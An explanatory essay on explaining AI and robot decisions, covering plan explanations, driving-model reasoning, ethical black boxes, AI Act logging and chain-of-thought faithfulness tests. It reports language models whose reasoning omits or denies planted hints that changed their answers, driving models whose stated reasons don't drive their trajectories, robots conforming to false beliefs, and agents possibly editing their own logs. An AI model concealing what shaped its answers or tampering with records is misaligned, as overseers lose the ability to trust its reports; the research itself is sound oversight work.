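People often ask contrastive questions, which have the form "Why this rather than that?" *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which 15 people looked at plans for three scenarios and asked whatever they wanted. About 90% of their 168 questions were contrastive and about a particular decision. The most common kind, with 75 questions, was why an action was in the plan.

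Fox and colleagues proposed using a planner to answer such questions. A planner is a program that takes a list of possible actions, with each action's required conditions and effects, and searches for a sequence that leads from the present situation to the goal. To answer "Why not A?", the program follows the original plan up to the disputed point, inserts the action the person expected, plans the rest from there, and compares the two plans.

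If the planner has to send the delivery robot into corridor A, the robot might travel for a minute, reach the locked door, come back and take corridor B. The trip would then last 8 minutes instead of 6. Fox and colleagues foresaw that a planner might undo the person's suggestion in this way. Forbidding the planner to return to the point of the dispute doesn't fully solve the problem, since it can rejoin the old plan a few steps later, but the difference between the two plans is still informative. Fox and colleagues add that the comparison must use a measure the person cares about. A plan that saves time may look poor to someone who wants to save battery charge.

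Krarup and colleagues built a working version, which turns each question into an extra constraint on the planning problem and shows the old and new plans side by side. They tested it on 840 automatically generated questions. For each of the twelve planning problems, the median increase in planning time was under 4 seconds, but for 86 questions the planner found no new plan within the time limit. Some of the new plans were better than the originals, because planners often return a good plan when finding the best one would take too long. A person who asks "Why not A?" may therefore be right to question the plan, and can use the comparison as evidence to contest the decision.

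In a further study, 20 people questioned a plan for warehouse robots and received an alternative. Ten saw the two plans with their differences and costs highlighted, and their median satisfaction was 4 out of 5. The median was 3 for the ten who saw the plans without highlighting. Because both groups received an alternative plan, the study supports highlighting the differences but doesn't show that replanning is better than another kind of explanation. Some participants also wanted to know the rules behind the plan. The receptionist might want this too, since she can learn from "8 minutes instead of 6" that corridor A would have been slower, but not about the door.

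### Correcting the observer's picture

A robot's actions can puzzle someone whose beliefs differ from the robot's, such as a receptionist who thinks a door is open. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) argue that a robot which explains its plan only in terms of its own model is delivering a soliloquy. They say it should instead correct whatever in the person's model makes the plan look wrong. For example, a robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may topple over. An operator who doesn't know this will think that the tucking wastes time, so the robot only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm.

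In their notation, M_R is the robot's model of the situation, M_H is the person's, and π is the best plan according to M_R. The explanation E is the smallest set of corrections, all taken from M_R, for which

cost of π in (M_H + E) = cost of the best plan in (M_H + E)

Once the person accepts the corrections, no other plan looks better. Suppose the receptionist falsely believes that the door in corridor A is open and that the lift works. Neither corridor route uses the lift.

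| What the robot tells her | Corridor A, as she sees it | Corridor B, as she sees it | Does B look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | no |
| the lift is broken | 4 minutes | 6 minutes | no |
| the door in A is locked | impossible | 6 minutes | yes |
| both | impossible | 6 minutes | yes |

The locked door explains why the plan uses corridor B. The lift is also broken, but that doesn't affect the choice. Telling her everything would work in this case, but if she had fifty mistaken beliefs about the building, correcting them all would make the relevant fact hard to find. A program that corrected only her beliefs about the actions in the plan would do worse, because it would find nothing to correct about corridor B and would never mention the door.

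The right explanation depends on what the person believes. If a maintenance worker also believes that there is a 5-minute route by the lift, telling him about the locked door won't be enough, because the lift still looks quicker than corridor B. He also needs to know why the lift isn't the better route.

This precision depends on two strong assumptions. The robot must know what the user believes, and the user must be able to work out the best plan as well as the planner can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by having a language model infer from the user's question where the user's beliefs differ from the robot's model. This is more realistic, but if the inference is wrong, the robot will correct a mistake that the user never made. There may also be several equally short explanations, and according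 to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), people value some corrections more than others that are equivalent in theory.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the idea on people in a 2018 sequel with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In one study, 22 participants played a search-and-rescue robot and explained its routes to a teammate with an outdated map. Those with no limit on length tended to list every difference between the maps, while those who had to be brief mostly gave the smallest set of differences that would explain the route. In another study, 27 people played the human commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best possible. They gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Most of those who requested an explanation judged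 the route correctly. However, the researchers had supplied the maps, so they knew exactly what each participant believed, information that a robot in a real building would not have.

### Doing what people expect

A robot can also avoid the need for an explanation by behaving as people expect. Researchers call this explicable planning, where a plan is explicable if it is close to what an observer would expect the robot to do. The European ethics documents use "explicability" differently, to mean that people can understand a system's decisions and that someone answers for them. A robot could behave as everyone expects without meeting either condition.

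The receptionist thinks corridor B takes 6 minutes and the best route takes 4, so the robot's plan has a gap of 2 minutes. The robot can't close the gap while the door is locked. But suppose the door is open and lunchtime crowds slow the robot, so corridor A takes it 7 minutes. Corridor B is still faster, but the robot could take A because the receptionist expects it to. The parcel would then arrive a minute later than by corridor B.

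Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, define the explicable plan as the one that minimises its cost plus its distance from the expected plan. They measure distance by comparing the actions in the two plans, the links between consecutive actions, and the sequence of situations the robot passes through. To learn how these differences affect people, they asked 20 licensed drivers to mark each action of a simulated self-driving car as explicable or not. They then trained a model to predict the share of actions that people would accept, and used it to guide the planner.

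Ten people rated the resulting plans for 13 new traffic problems. For all 13, they found more of the actions in these plans explicable than in the most efficient plans. Some improvements did not reduce efficiency, such as having a car indicate before changing lanes instead of afterwards, which only changes the order of its actions. In seven problems, though, the explicable plan was less efficient.

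Kulkarni and colleagues also used a real delivery robot. By the robot's calculation, the best plan was to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, whereas the explicable plan delivered them separately and required extra trips. The researchers treat these trips as a drawback of meeting people's expectations. However, people expect separate trips because drinks can spill, and the robot's calculation left out this risk. When a robot's behaviour surprises people, its objective may be flawed.

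Explicable routes can be much less efficient. In the search-and-rescue game, the robot's best routes had an average route cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Fully explicable routes needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16, while compromise routes averaged 8.5 with one correction. These averages come from partly different maps, so the ratios are rough, but they suggest that a short explanation is often more efficient than a long detour. Players still asked for an explanation of about a third of the explicable routes, perhaps because they weren't sure of their own route-finding.

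Explicable behaviour can also reinforce false beliefs. If the robot keeps using corridor A at lunchtime, the receptionist will go on believing that A is the fastest route. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could deceive people by conforming to their mistaken expectations.

### Trust with and without explanations

In most of these studies, every participant could get an explanation, but Winikoff included a group that got none. After unreliable answers were filtered out, 104 participants remained. They had read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.5 and 3.67 out of 5 for the two machines, compared with 3.0 and 3.17. But the group that got no explanation had medians of 3.33 and 3.5, and neither kind of explanation did significantly better than none. In two of the six scenarios,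 people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got no explanation.

Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. They may also have given readers something to disagree with, which isn't necessarily bad. The contrastive explanations had a weakness too, because the program had to guess which alternative people had in mind. In one scenario, it explained why the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake but left out that the pancake was ready to turn, and readers preferred the full explanation.

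In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people compared three styles of explanation for a robot's movements and rated a richer one as more complete, which suggests that shorter explanations are not always better. They also rated the robot as more dependable with that style, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.134).

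### Controllers learned from data

All these methods need a planner or a program with explicit goals and conditions. Many newer robots instead have a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Developers train it to imitate recorded behaviour, or use reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and the training program makes high-scoring ones more likely. The network contains no list of goals and no line of code specifying that a locked door blocks the way.

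Engineers can explain an action by changing the scene and watching how the action changes, or by training another network to predict the results of different actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) sets a sensible goal for such explanations, which is to let people who aren't AI experts identify which features of the surroundings led to an unwanted action.

Developers of self-driving cars have tried using the driving model itself to generate explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and produces a text, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", followed by a trajectory, the series of positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds. Passengers can read the text easily, but it explains the braking only if the reason it gives is what caused the car to brake.

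The recorded drives used for training don't include the drivers' reasons. *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a way to add them. A program identifies the car's manoeuvre, such as braking or moving left, from a segment that runs from three seconds before a given moment to six seconds after. Vision-language models then generate possible reasons based on the scene and the manoeuvre, and the program keeps the one that fits best. The driving model learns to produce both the reason and the manoeuvre. But the reason is a guess made after the fact, and it may be wrong. For example, the label might mention a distant traffic light when the driver actually braked because a child in the back seat screamed.

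A second stage of training often uses reinforcement learning to bring the trajectory closer to the recorded one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) checked whether this also improves the reasons. They compared Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo before and after this stage on 200 scenes. The trajectories often improved even when the reasons didn't fit the scene or had got worse.

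Some developers therefore directly reward agreement between reasoning and action. According to *Commit2Drive* (2026), the training method for Alpamayo-R1 includes such a reward. Foutter and colleagues also train a critic, a separate model that checks whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification, and the trajectory fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Using the critic's scores as a reward improved their measure of faithfulness by 4% over a model trained for agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over one trained only on trajectory error. In artificially altered rare scenes, the model was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading existing model. The researchers note that passing all these checks is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a network could produce a consistent explanation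 while computing the trajectory in some other way.

### Changing the reason and watching the car

The most direct test is to replace the model's reason with a different one and see whether the trajectory changes, as researchers also do with the chain of thought of language models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did this with four driving models. For instance, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right into "nudge right" because of a truck on the left, while the camera images stayed the same. Any change of wording can disturb a network slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

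effect = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between matching points on the old and new trajectories. For scale, the researchers blanked out the cameras and measured how far the trajectory moved. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and checked whether the car ended up on the side named in the text. The table gives results for the three models they tested on the same 349 driving events, with each effect as a share of the shift from blanking the cameras.

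| Model | Car ended up on the stated side | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 scenes | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 scenes | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes | 19% | under 1% |

AutoVLA usually drove in the direction stated in its text, and did so in 187 of 202 scenes from another dataset. But deleting the text affected its trajectory more than changing the decision in it, so the text apparently did little to determine the manoeuvre. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which may shape both the text and the manoeuvre. Alpamayo-1.5 reacted more to changes in the decision, but its stated direction matched its path no more often than expected by chance.

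The result for Alpamayo may be somewhat too harsh. Its texts include small corrections, such as nudging right around a truck, and a car that does this on a road curving left will still end up to the left. But the curves should roughly cancel out over many scenes, and the typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were only a centimetre apart for Alpamayo-1.5, compared with about seven metres for AutoVLA on the other dataset.

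Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to erase the object that a model's text had named as the reason, along with its shadows and reflections. The new texts consistently stopped mentioning the object, so they did depend on the scene. The planned trajectories didn't always change to match. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from nudging right to nudging left, but its planned path stayed about the same.

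Other tests also found a weak link between the stated reasons and the trajectories. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration into the same scene, and the trajectories stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either its cameras or a record of the car's recent motion. It found no measurable effect of the text in Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The two tests used different edits and measures, but in both the text mattered far less than the cameras. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites a finding that small changes to the images can make Alpamayo-R1 plan a collision while its stated reason stays the same.

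An accident investigator should therefore not treat a driving model's text as evidence of why the car moved as it did. Developers can at least stop the car from contradicting its text. *Commit2Drive* describes monitors that compare the stated reasoning with the planned trajectory during driving and reject mismatches, and notes that guaranteed limits on behaviour still come mainly from rule-based software outside the model. Such a monitor could detect a planned left turn when the text describes a right turn. It would not detect a false explanation, such as text citing a pedestrian when the car braked for a shadow, unless it also checked whether there was a pedestrian.

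## Records of decisions and of the data behind them

An accident investigator who can't rely on a car's own written explanation needs a record made during the drive. Likewise, a loan applicant who was refused needs a record made when the bank decided.

### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

Suppose the applicant complains five months after the refusal, and the bank has retrained its model twice since then. An auditor who wants to check the decision would load the old model, enter her data and see whether it returns 0.8 again. For this, the auditor needs:

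- The inputs as the model received them. Her application form isn't enough, because the bank's software may have converted her income to a yearly figure or filled a blank field with an average.
- The version of the model, and the stored model itself. A version number is useless if the bank has deleted the file.
- The output, the threshold and any confidence estimate. A robot's record also needs its internal state, such as its belief that a door was locked.
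- What people did, including who looked at the case and whether they changed anything.
- The time of each event, from clocks that agree with each other.
- The origin of the training data, and of the applicant's own data.

If the old model now returns 0.6, the record is incomplete or somebody has altered it. If it returns 0.8, the record is probably complete and unaltered, but its contents may still be wrong, because a clerical error about a default would produce the same score every time. To find the error, the auditor has to know which credit agency supplied the entry and when.

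Training data need similar records. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* describes giving each data set a unique identifier and each training run its own number, so that engineers can trace a model back to its data and reconstruct how they made it. An auditor could then discover, for example, that all the past borrowers in the training file came from one city.

### A flight recorder for robots

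Larger aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern recorders log more than 1,000 quantities. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed an equivalent for robots that would continuously record sensor readings and internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident.

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed recording the successive states of a robot's "ethical governor", the component that applies ethical rules, so that an investigator could discover "exactly why" the robot made a wrong decision. This could work for the care robot that ranks safety above autonomy, since its reasoning consists of readable rules. It would help much less with a robot that has a learned policy, because nobody can read its internal states in this way.

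Five years later, the draft technical standard *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) specified three kinds of record. One identifies the robot and names a person responsible for it, with contact details. Another gives the number of records the box holds and the dates of the oldest and newest. The rest contain the operational data, and when the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. A box that holds 3,600 records and writes one every second would therefore keep only the last hour, so somebody has to secure the data soon after an accident.

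The operational records can include the position the software commanded for each motor and the position the motor actually reached, which lets an investigator distinguish a bad command from a motor that failed to carry out a good one. Other fields cover battery level, touch and infrared sensors, sound clips, camera images, typed commands, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. Apart from the time and some bookkeeping, all these fields are optional, including the decision and its reason, so a manufacturer could follow the draft and still leave an investigator with very little information.

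Data may flow only from the robot to the box, so that the box can't affect the robot's behaviour. This rule conflicts with one of the suggested uses, because a robot that consulted its own box to answer "Why did you just do that?" would be reading from it, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. Each record also carries a checksum, a short number calculated from its contents to detect corruption. The draft calls for a non-cryptographic checksum, which catches accidental damage. Someone who deliberately altered a record could calculate a matching checksum, so the box would need other protection against tampering.

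### Two accidents in a warehouse

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested such recorders by staging accidents and asking volunteers to investigate them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one staged in February 2024 that involved an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things.

In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he quarrels with his supervisor, Mike. They scuffle and Mike falls. Mike accuses Paul of pushing him with the machine's extra strength, which Paul denies. Paul then goes back to work alone, against his manager's advice, and a box falls on his face. He says the exoskeleton stopped responding. His manager thinks he was upset and made a wrong movement.

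Two investigators, who had not seen the enactment or the script, inspected the scene, interviewed everyone and then read the log. Every second, it recorded six values for muscle sensor readings and the decisions based on them, and six for the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. When Paul fell, every value dropped to zero. The investigators concluded with high confidence that the exoskeleton had lost power, and they were right, because the organisers had disconnected it. The log supported Paul's account of the machine over his manager's, although Paul had broken the company's safety rules by working unsupervised.

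The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a real and unplanned fault had kept the muscle-sensor data out of the record. The low sampling rate was another weakness, since a shove can last less than a second.

Even the evidence of power loss was ambiguous, because a row of zeros could also mean that the recorder had failed. The researchers therefore recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that the robot is powered up and working. The investigators had trouble reading the data without an exoskeleton expert and asked for software to plot or replay it. They also thought that studying the log before the interviews would have helped them ask better questions, but warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading because it records only part of what happened.

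This was a single staged accident, and no second team investigated it without the log for comparison. The lead investigator had also previously co-written work on robot accidents with members of the project. The exercise is good evidence that a simple log can settle some disputes between witnesses, but it does not show how often a log would do so.

### Grading transparency

A manufacturer that wants to know how much to record can consult *IEEE 7001-2021* (IEEE Standards Association, 2022), a voluntary standard from an international engineering association. Its stated aim is to set measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), a paper by the standard's drafters, defines five groups with different needs: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses.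 For each group, a system gets a level from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and each level requires a particular feature.

The draft's levels for accident investigators, in the version for robots, build on one another:

| Level | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs |
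| 3 | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators in the warehouse, who struggled to read their data, were in effect asking for level 5. The scale for users is different. It starts with a manual, followed by an interactive guide, and then a robot that can answer "Why did you just do that?" (level 3) and "What would you do if...?" (level 4). Some of the higher levels were deliberately set beyond what most robots could do in 2021.

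They illustrate the method with RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear that talks, crawls and recognises faces through cameras in its eyes.

| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual for parents, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | The toy announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | A toy-safety certificate, with descriptions of the system and its validation |
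| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment |

The toy was given its level for investigators only because the drafters assumed that the manufacturer had added a log. An earlier risk assessment had found that the toy had none, which would have made accidents almost impossible to investigate.

A second example applies the scale to a hospital cleaning robot that hasn't been built yet. The fictional manufacturer aims for level 3 for investigators, so the robot will log its high-level decisions but not the reasons for them. The manufacturer considers logging the reasons unnecessary because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Having to write down why a higher level isn't needed is one of the more useful parts of the method, because an outsider can challenge the explanation.

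The levels make vague promises testable, but they measure whether a feature exists, not how well it works. A robot that answers every "why" question with a plausible guess might appear to reach level 3 for users, although the standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest. Checking honesty would require faithfulness tests like those researchers use on explanations. A product also complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so one that "complies with IEEE 7001" could offer nothing more than a manual. The drafters call that statement misleading on its own and want manufacturers to report the level for each group.

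The five groups suit robots better than loan decisions, even though the drafters say the standard covers loan recommendation systems. A loan applicant doesn't operate the bank's model, so she isn't a user in the ordinary sense. The levels for the general public start with telling people that they are dealing with a machine and what data it collects, which wouldn't help her dispute a score.

### What the AI Act requires

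IEEE 7001 is voluntary, but the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, this requirement applies from December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and from August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match, and who verified the result. If a stadium used such a system to look for terrorists, the log would have to include the image of an innocent fan whom the system wrongly matched, but not the image of a terrorist whom it missed.

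For all other high-risk systems, the law lists the purposes a log must serve instead of what it must contain. The log has to help people notice risks and substantial changes to the system, and help the provider (the company that develops or markets it) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor how it works. The list does not include reconstructing one applicant's refusal. The article does require traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. A regulator could reasonably read that as covering individual credit decisions, but a bank might argue that it requires less.

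Technical standards are supposed to specify the details. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies, groups the events to log by the purposes in Article 12. It also covers reassessing which events to log and protecting the logs. In June, Smith (2026) noted in *Two standards, one architecture* that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final.

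Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Providers must keep the technical documentation available for ten years, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act. Two years after a refusal, a regulator could therefore still read how the system worked in general but might find no record of the individual case. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, banks keep their logs with the records that financial services law requires, so the logs about a rejected job applicant may be deleted sooner than those about a rejected borrower.

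Authorities can obtain a provider's logs by making a reasoned request, and must treat them as confidential. None of these articles gives the affected person access to the logs. That person's rights come from other parts of the law.

### Where the data came from

Article 10 of the AI Act turns part of the 2018 panel's call for transparent data provenance into a duty for providers that train high-risk systems. Their data management must cover where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, and steps such as labelling and cleaning. They must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could lead to discrimination.

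Providers also have to state their assumptions about what the data measure. This would have helped the hospital that treated the sickest flu patients first. If its developers had written down that they were using, say, past spending on care as a measure of sickness, a reviewer could have asked whether some patients had been ill without receiving care.

This documentation goes to authorities, not to the public. Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, also have to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for the content of these summaries. A newspaper might learn from a summary that a developer had probably used its articles, but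 because the summary covers the whole training set, it doesn't show which documents influenced a particular answer.

### Recorders in vehicles

Road vehicles have had stricter recording rules for longer. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019, all new cars and vans have needed an event data recorder since July 2024, and new types of lorries and buses have needed one since January 2026. The recorder stores data such as speed, braking and the state of the safety systems from shortly before a collision until just after it. Drivers can't switch it off, and it may not store anything that identifies the individual vehicle or its owner.

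If a car can drive itself, such a recorder may not show who was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention, therefore requires a second recorder. It logs when the system was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, when the driver overrode it and when it began an emergency manoeuvre, along with the time and the software version. A court can use this log to decide whether the person or the system was in control. But the regulation does not require this recorder to store what the system's sensors detected or why the system braked.

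The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why. Knowing that a car failed to brake at 14:03 helps to establish liability. To fix the fault and prevent another crash, engineers need to know whether the software failed to detect the pedestrian, detected her but predicted that she would stop, or sent a braking command that got no response.

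### Agents that take thousands of steps

The logs of software agents can be too long for anyone to read. An agent here is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, such as opening a file or sending an email, and reading the result. A full log contains the text the model received at each step, what it wrote, the tool it used, the result the tool returned and the time. The results matter because an auditor often can't get them again. A website may have changed since, and many models choose their words partly at random, so a second run may take a different course.

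If an agent takes 5,000 steps to complete a task, a person who spends 20 seconds on each would need almost 28 hours to read the log. An organisation could have people read a random sample, but they would probably miss a single harmful step. It could use a program that searches for known danger signs, such as deleted files, but this would miss anything its programmers hadn't foreseen. It could also have a second language model read the whole log and pass suspicious steps to a person. If that model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, the person would have about 50 false alarms to check after every task. A reader that judges steps one at a time may also overlook harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless.

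An agent with broad access to a computer might also be able to change its own log. A sensible precaution is to follow the one-way rule from the ethical black box and send each entry to a system that the agent can't edit.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for work that people and AI share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to do what. For example, a company might tell an agent to sort 400 job applications, and a manager might approve its shortlist within seconds. The log would show the agent's steps and the manager's click, but it might not show that the agent had effectively rejected 390 people, or that the manager believed a colleague had already checked the list.

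The paper proposes that records also show when authority passes from one party to another, how the system's actual role compares with its stated one, where people exercised oversight, and who owned the final decision. It illustrates the proposal with an artificial hiring process and a real Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds. These examples make the gap easy to see, but they don't test whether busy staff would fill in such records accurately.

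### Why a log may not give the reason

A log is more useful for explaining a decision if someone can run the decision again. If a bank has kept the model and the applicant's inputs, an auditor can still look for the reasons for a refusal years later. The decisions that led to a crash are harder to rerun because the scene is gone and the recorder may have stored only part of it.

Adding reasons to the log doesn't fully solve the problem. The IEEE 7001 working group disagreed over whether raw records were enough or whether a system should put them in context, because a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce errors. An investigator should therefore want both the software's stated reason and the raw data to check it against.

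Privacy is a reason to record and disclose less. A care robot's most useful evidence would be sound and video from inside someone's home, and RoboTED's explanations might reveal things about the child who owns it. The hospital cleaning robot avoids this by recording no personal data, but its log might then not show whom it bumped into. Companies also often withhold details of a system to protect it from attackers, and the AI Act lets police forces leave sensitive operational data out of their reports. An independent investigator with a duty of confidentiality can resolve some of these conflicts by reading material that is withheld from the public.

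### What a clean record proves

Records of many decisions together form a track record, which the 2018 panel also wanted. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) note that people trust airliners partly because of their outstanding safety record. Winfield and Jirotka attribute that record to good design, strict certification and public investigation of accidents. A new robot has no such record, and a short record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

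Suppose a delivery robot has made 3,000 trips without injuring anyone. If each trip independently has a chance p of causing an injury, the chance of n trips without injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which here is 1 in 1,000. So a robot that injures someone once every 1,000 trips on average, or about every three weeks at 50 trips a day, would still have about a 5% chance of producing the same record.

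Even this calculation is reliable only if future trips resemble past ones. If the robot has never driven on ice, its 3,000 trips are weak evidence of how it will behave there. A software update can also make the old record less relevant, since those trips were made with a different program. And if employees stepped in 40 times to stop the robot, the clean record is partly due to them, which nobody would know unless the log included those interventions.

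The panel also asked for past behaviour to be comprehensible, which matters most when conditions change. If engineers know that the robot stopped for pedestrians because its camera detected them in daylight, they can expect problems after dark, even if it has completed many daytime trips.

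## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

A language model, a neural network that generates text one word or piece of a word at a time, can give reasons when asked, whereas engineers have to work out why a delivery robot stopped for pedestrians. Suppose the bank gives the loan application to a language model instead of its scoring model, and it answers "refuse". When an employee asks why, the model writes that two recent defaults outweigh a stable job. This explanation is clear and relevant, but the model could have argued just as fluently for approval, so the bank still doesn't know whether the defaults led to the refusal.

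A self-explanation, meaning the reasons a model gives for its own answer, usually comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced it. The model generates it from the application, the answer and what it learned in training about how people explain such decisions. A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. The model processes this text when it generates the answer, so the chain can influence the answer. But so can anything in the application, such as the address, even if the chain doesn't mention it.

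*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely that self-explanations come from genuine introspection. It also notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its predictions less accurate. A bank that asks a model for reasons may therefore get different decisions than if it hadn't asked.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can tell from a text alone what caused a model to write it, but researchers can introduce an influence and check whether the text mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this test for language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they biased the prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their chains of thought did not mention it.

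In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, applied a version of the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, adding a hint that the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model now answers D, they conclude that the hint changed its answer, and they check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The result is a rate:

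faithfulness rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

Young puts the rate at which models mentioned the hint at 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates modestly before the gains levelled off. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites some chains that stated the question contained no hints, although the hint had demonstrably affected the answer.

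Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Young ran the test on 12 newer or comparable open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted the rate poorly, since two models with 32 billion weights had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

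The kind of hint and the method of judging both made a large difference. Young also used a procedure that took less computation. It searched the chain of thought for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
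|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The hint about the professor's opinion shows why the two methods disagree. A chain might mention the professor, then reach D by what looks like an independent argument. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer, so it could reject this one. Most people would want the stricter standard for a loan decision, because an applicant could read a letter that mentions her address in passing and still not learn that the address decided the matter.

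Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer that a user sees, this time using only a word search. On average, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement. Part of the gap may also arise because the prompt told the models to select one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how it was reached. In either case, a bank that kept only the final answer would lose most of the evidence.

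### What the hint test can miss

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young gives three likely reasons: the newer hints were more explicit, the model may have received updates, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and a company could make its model look about twice as faithful by choosing favourable hints and a favourable judge.

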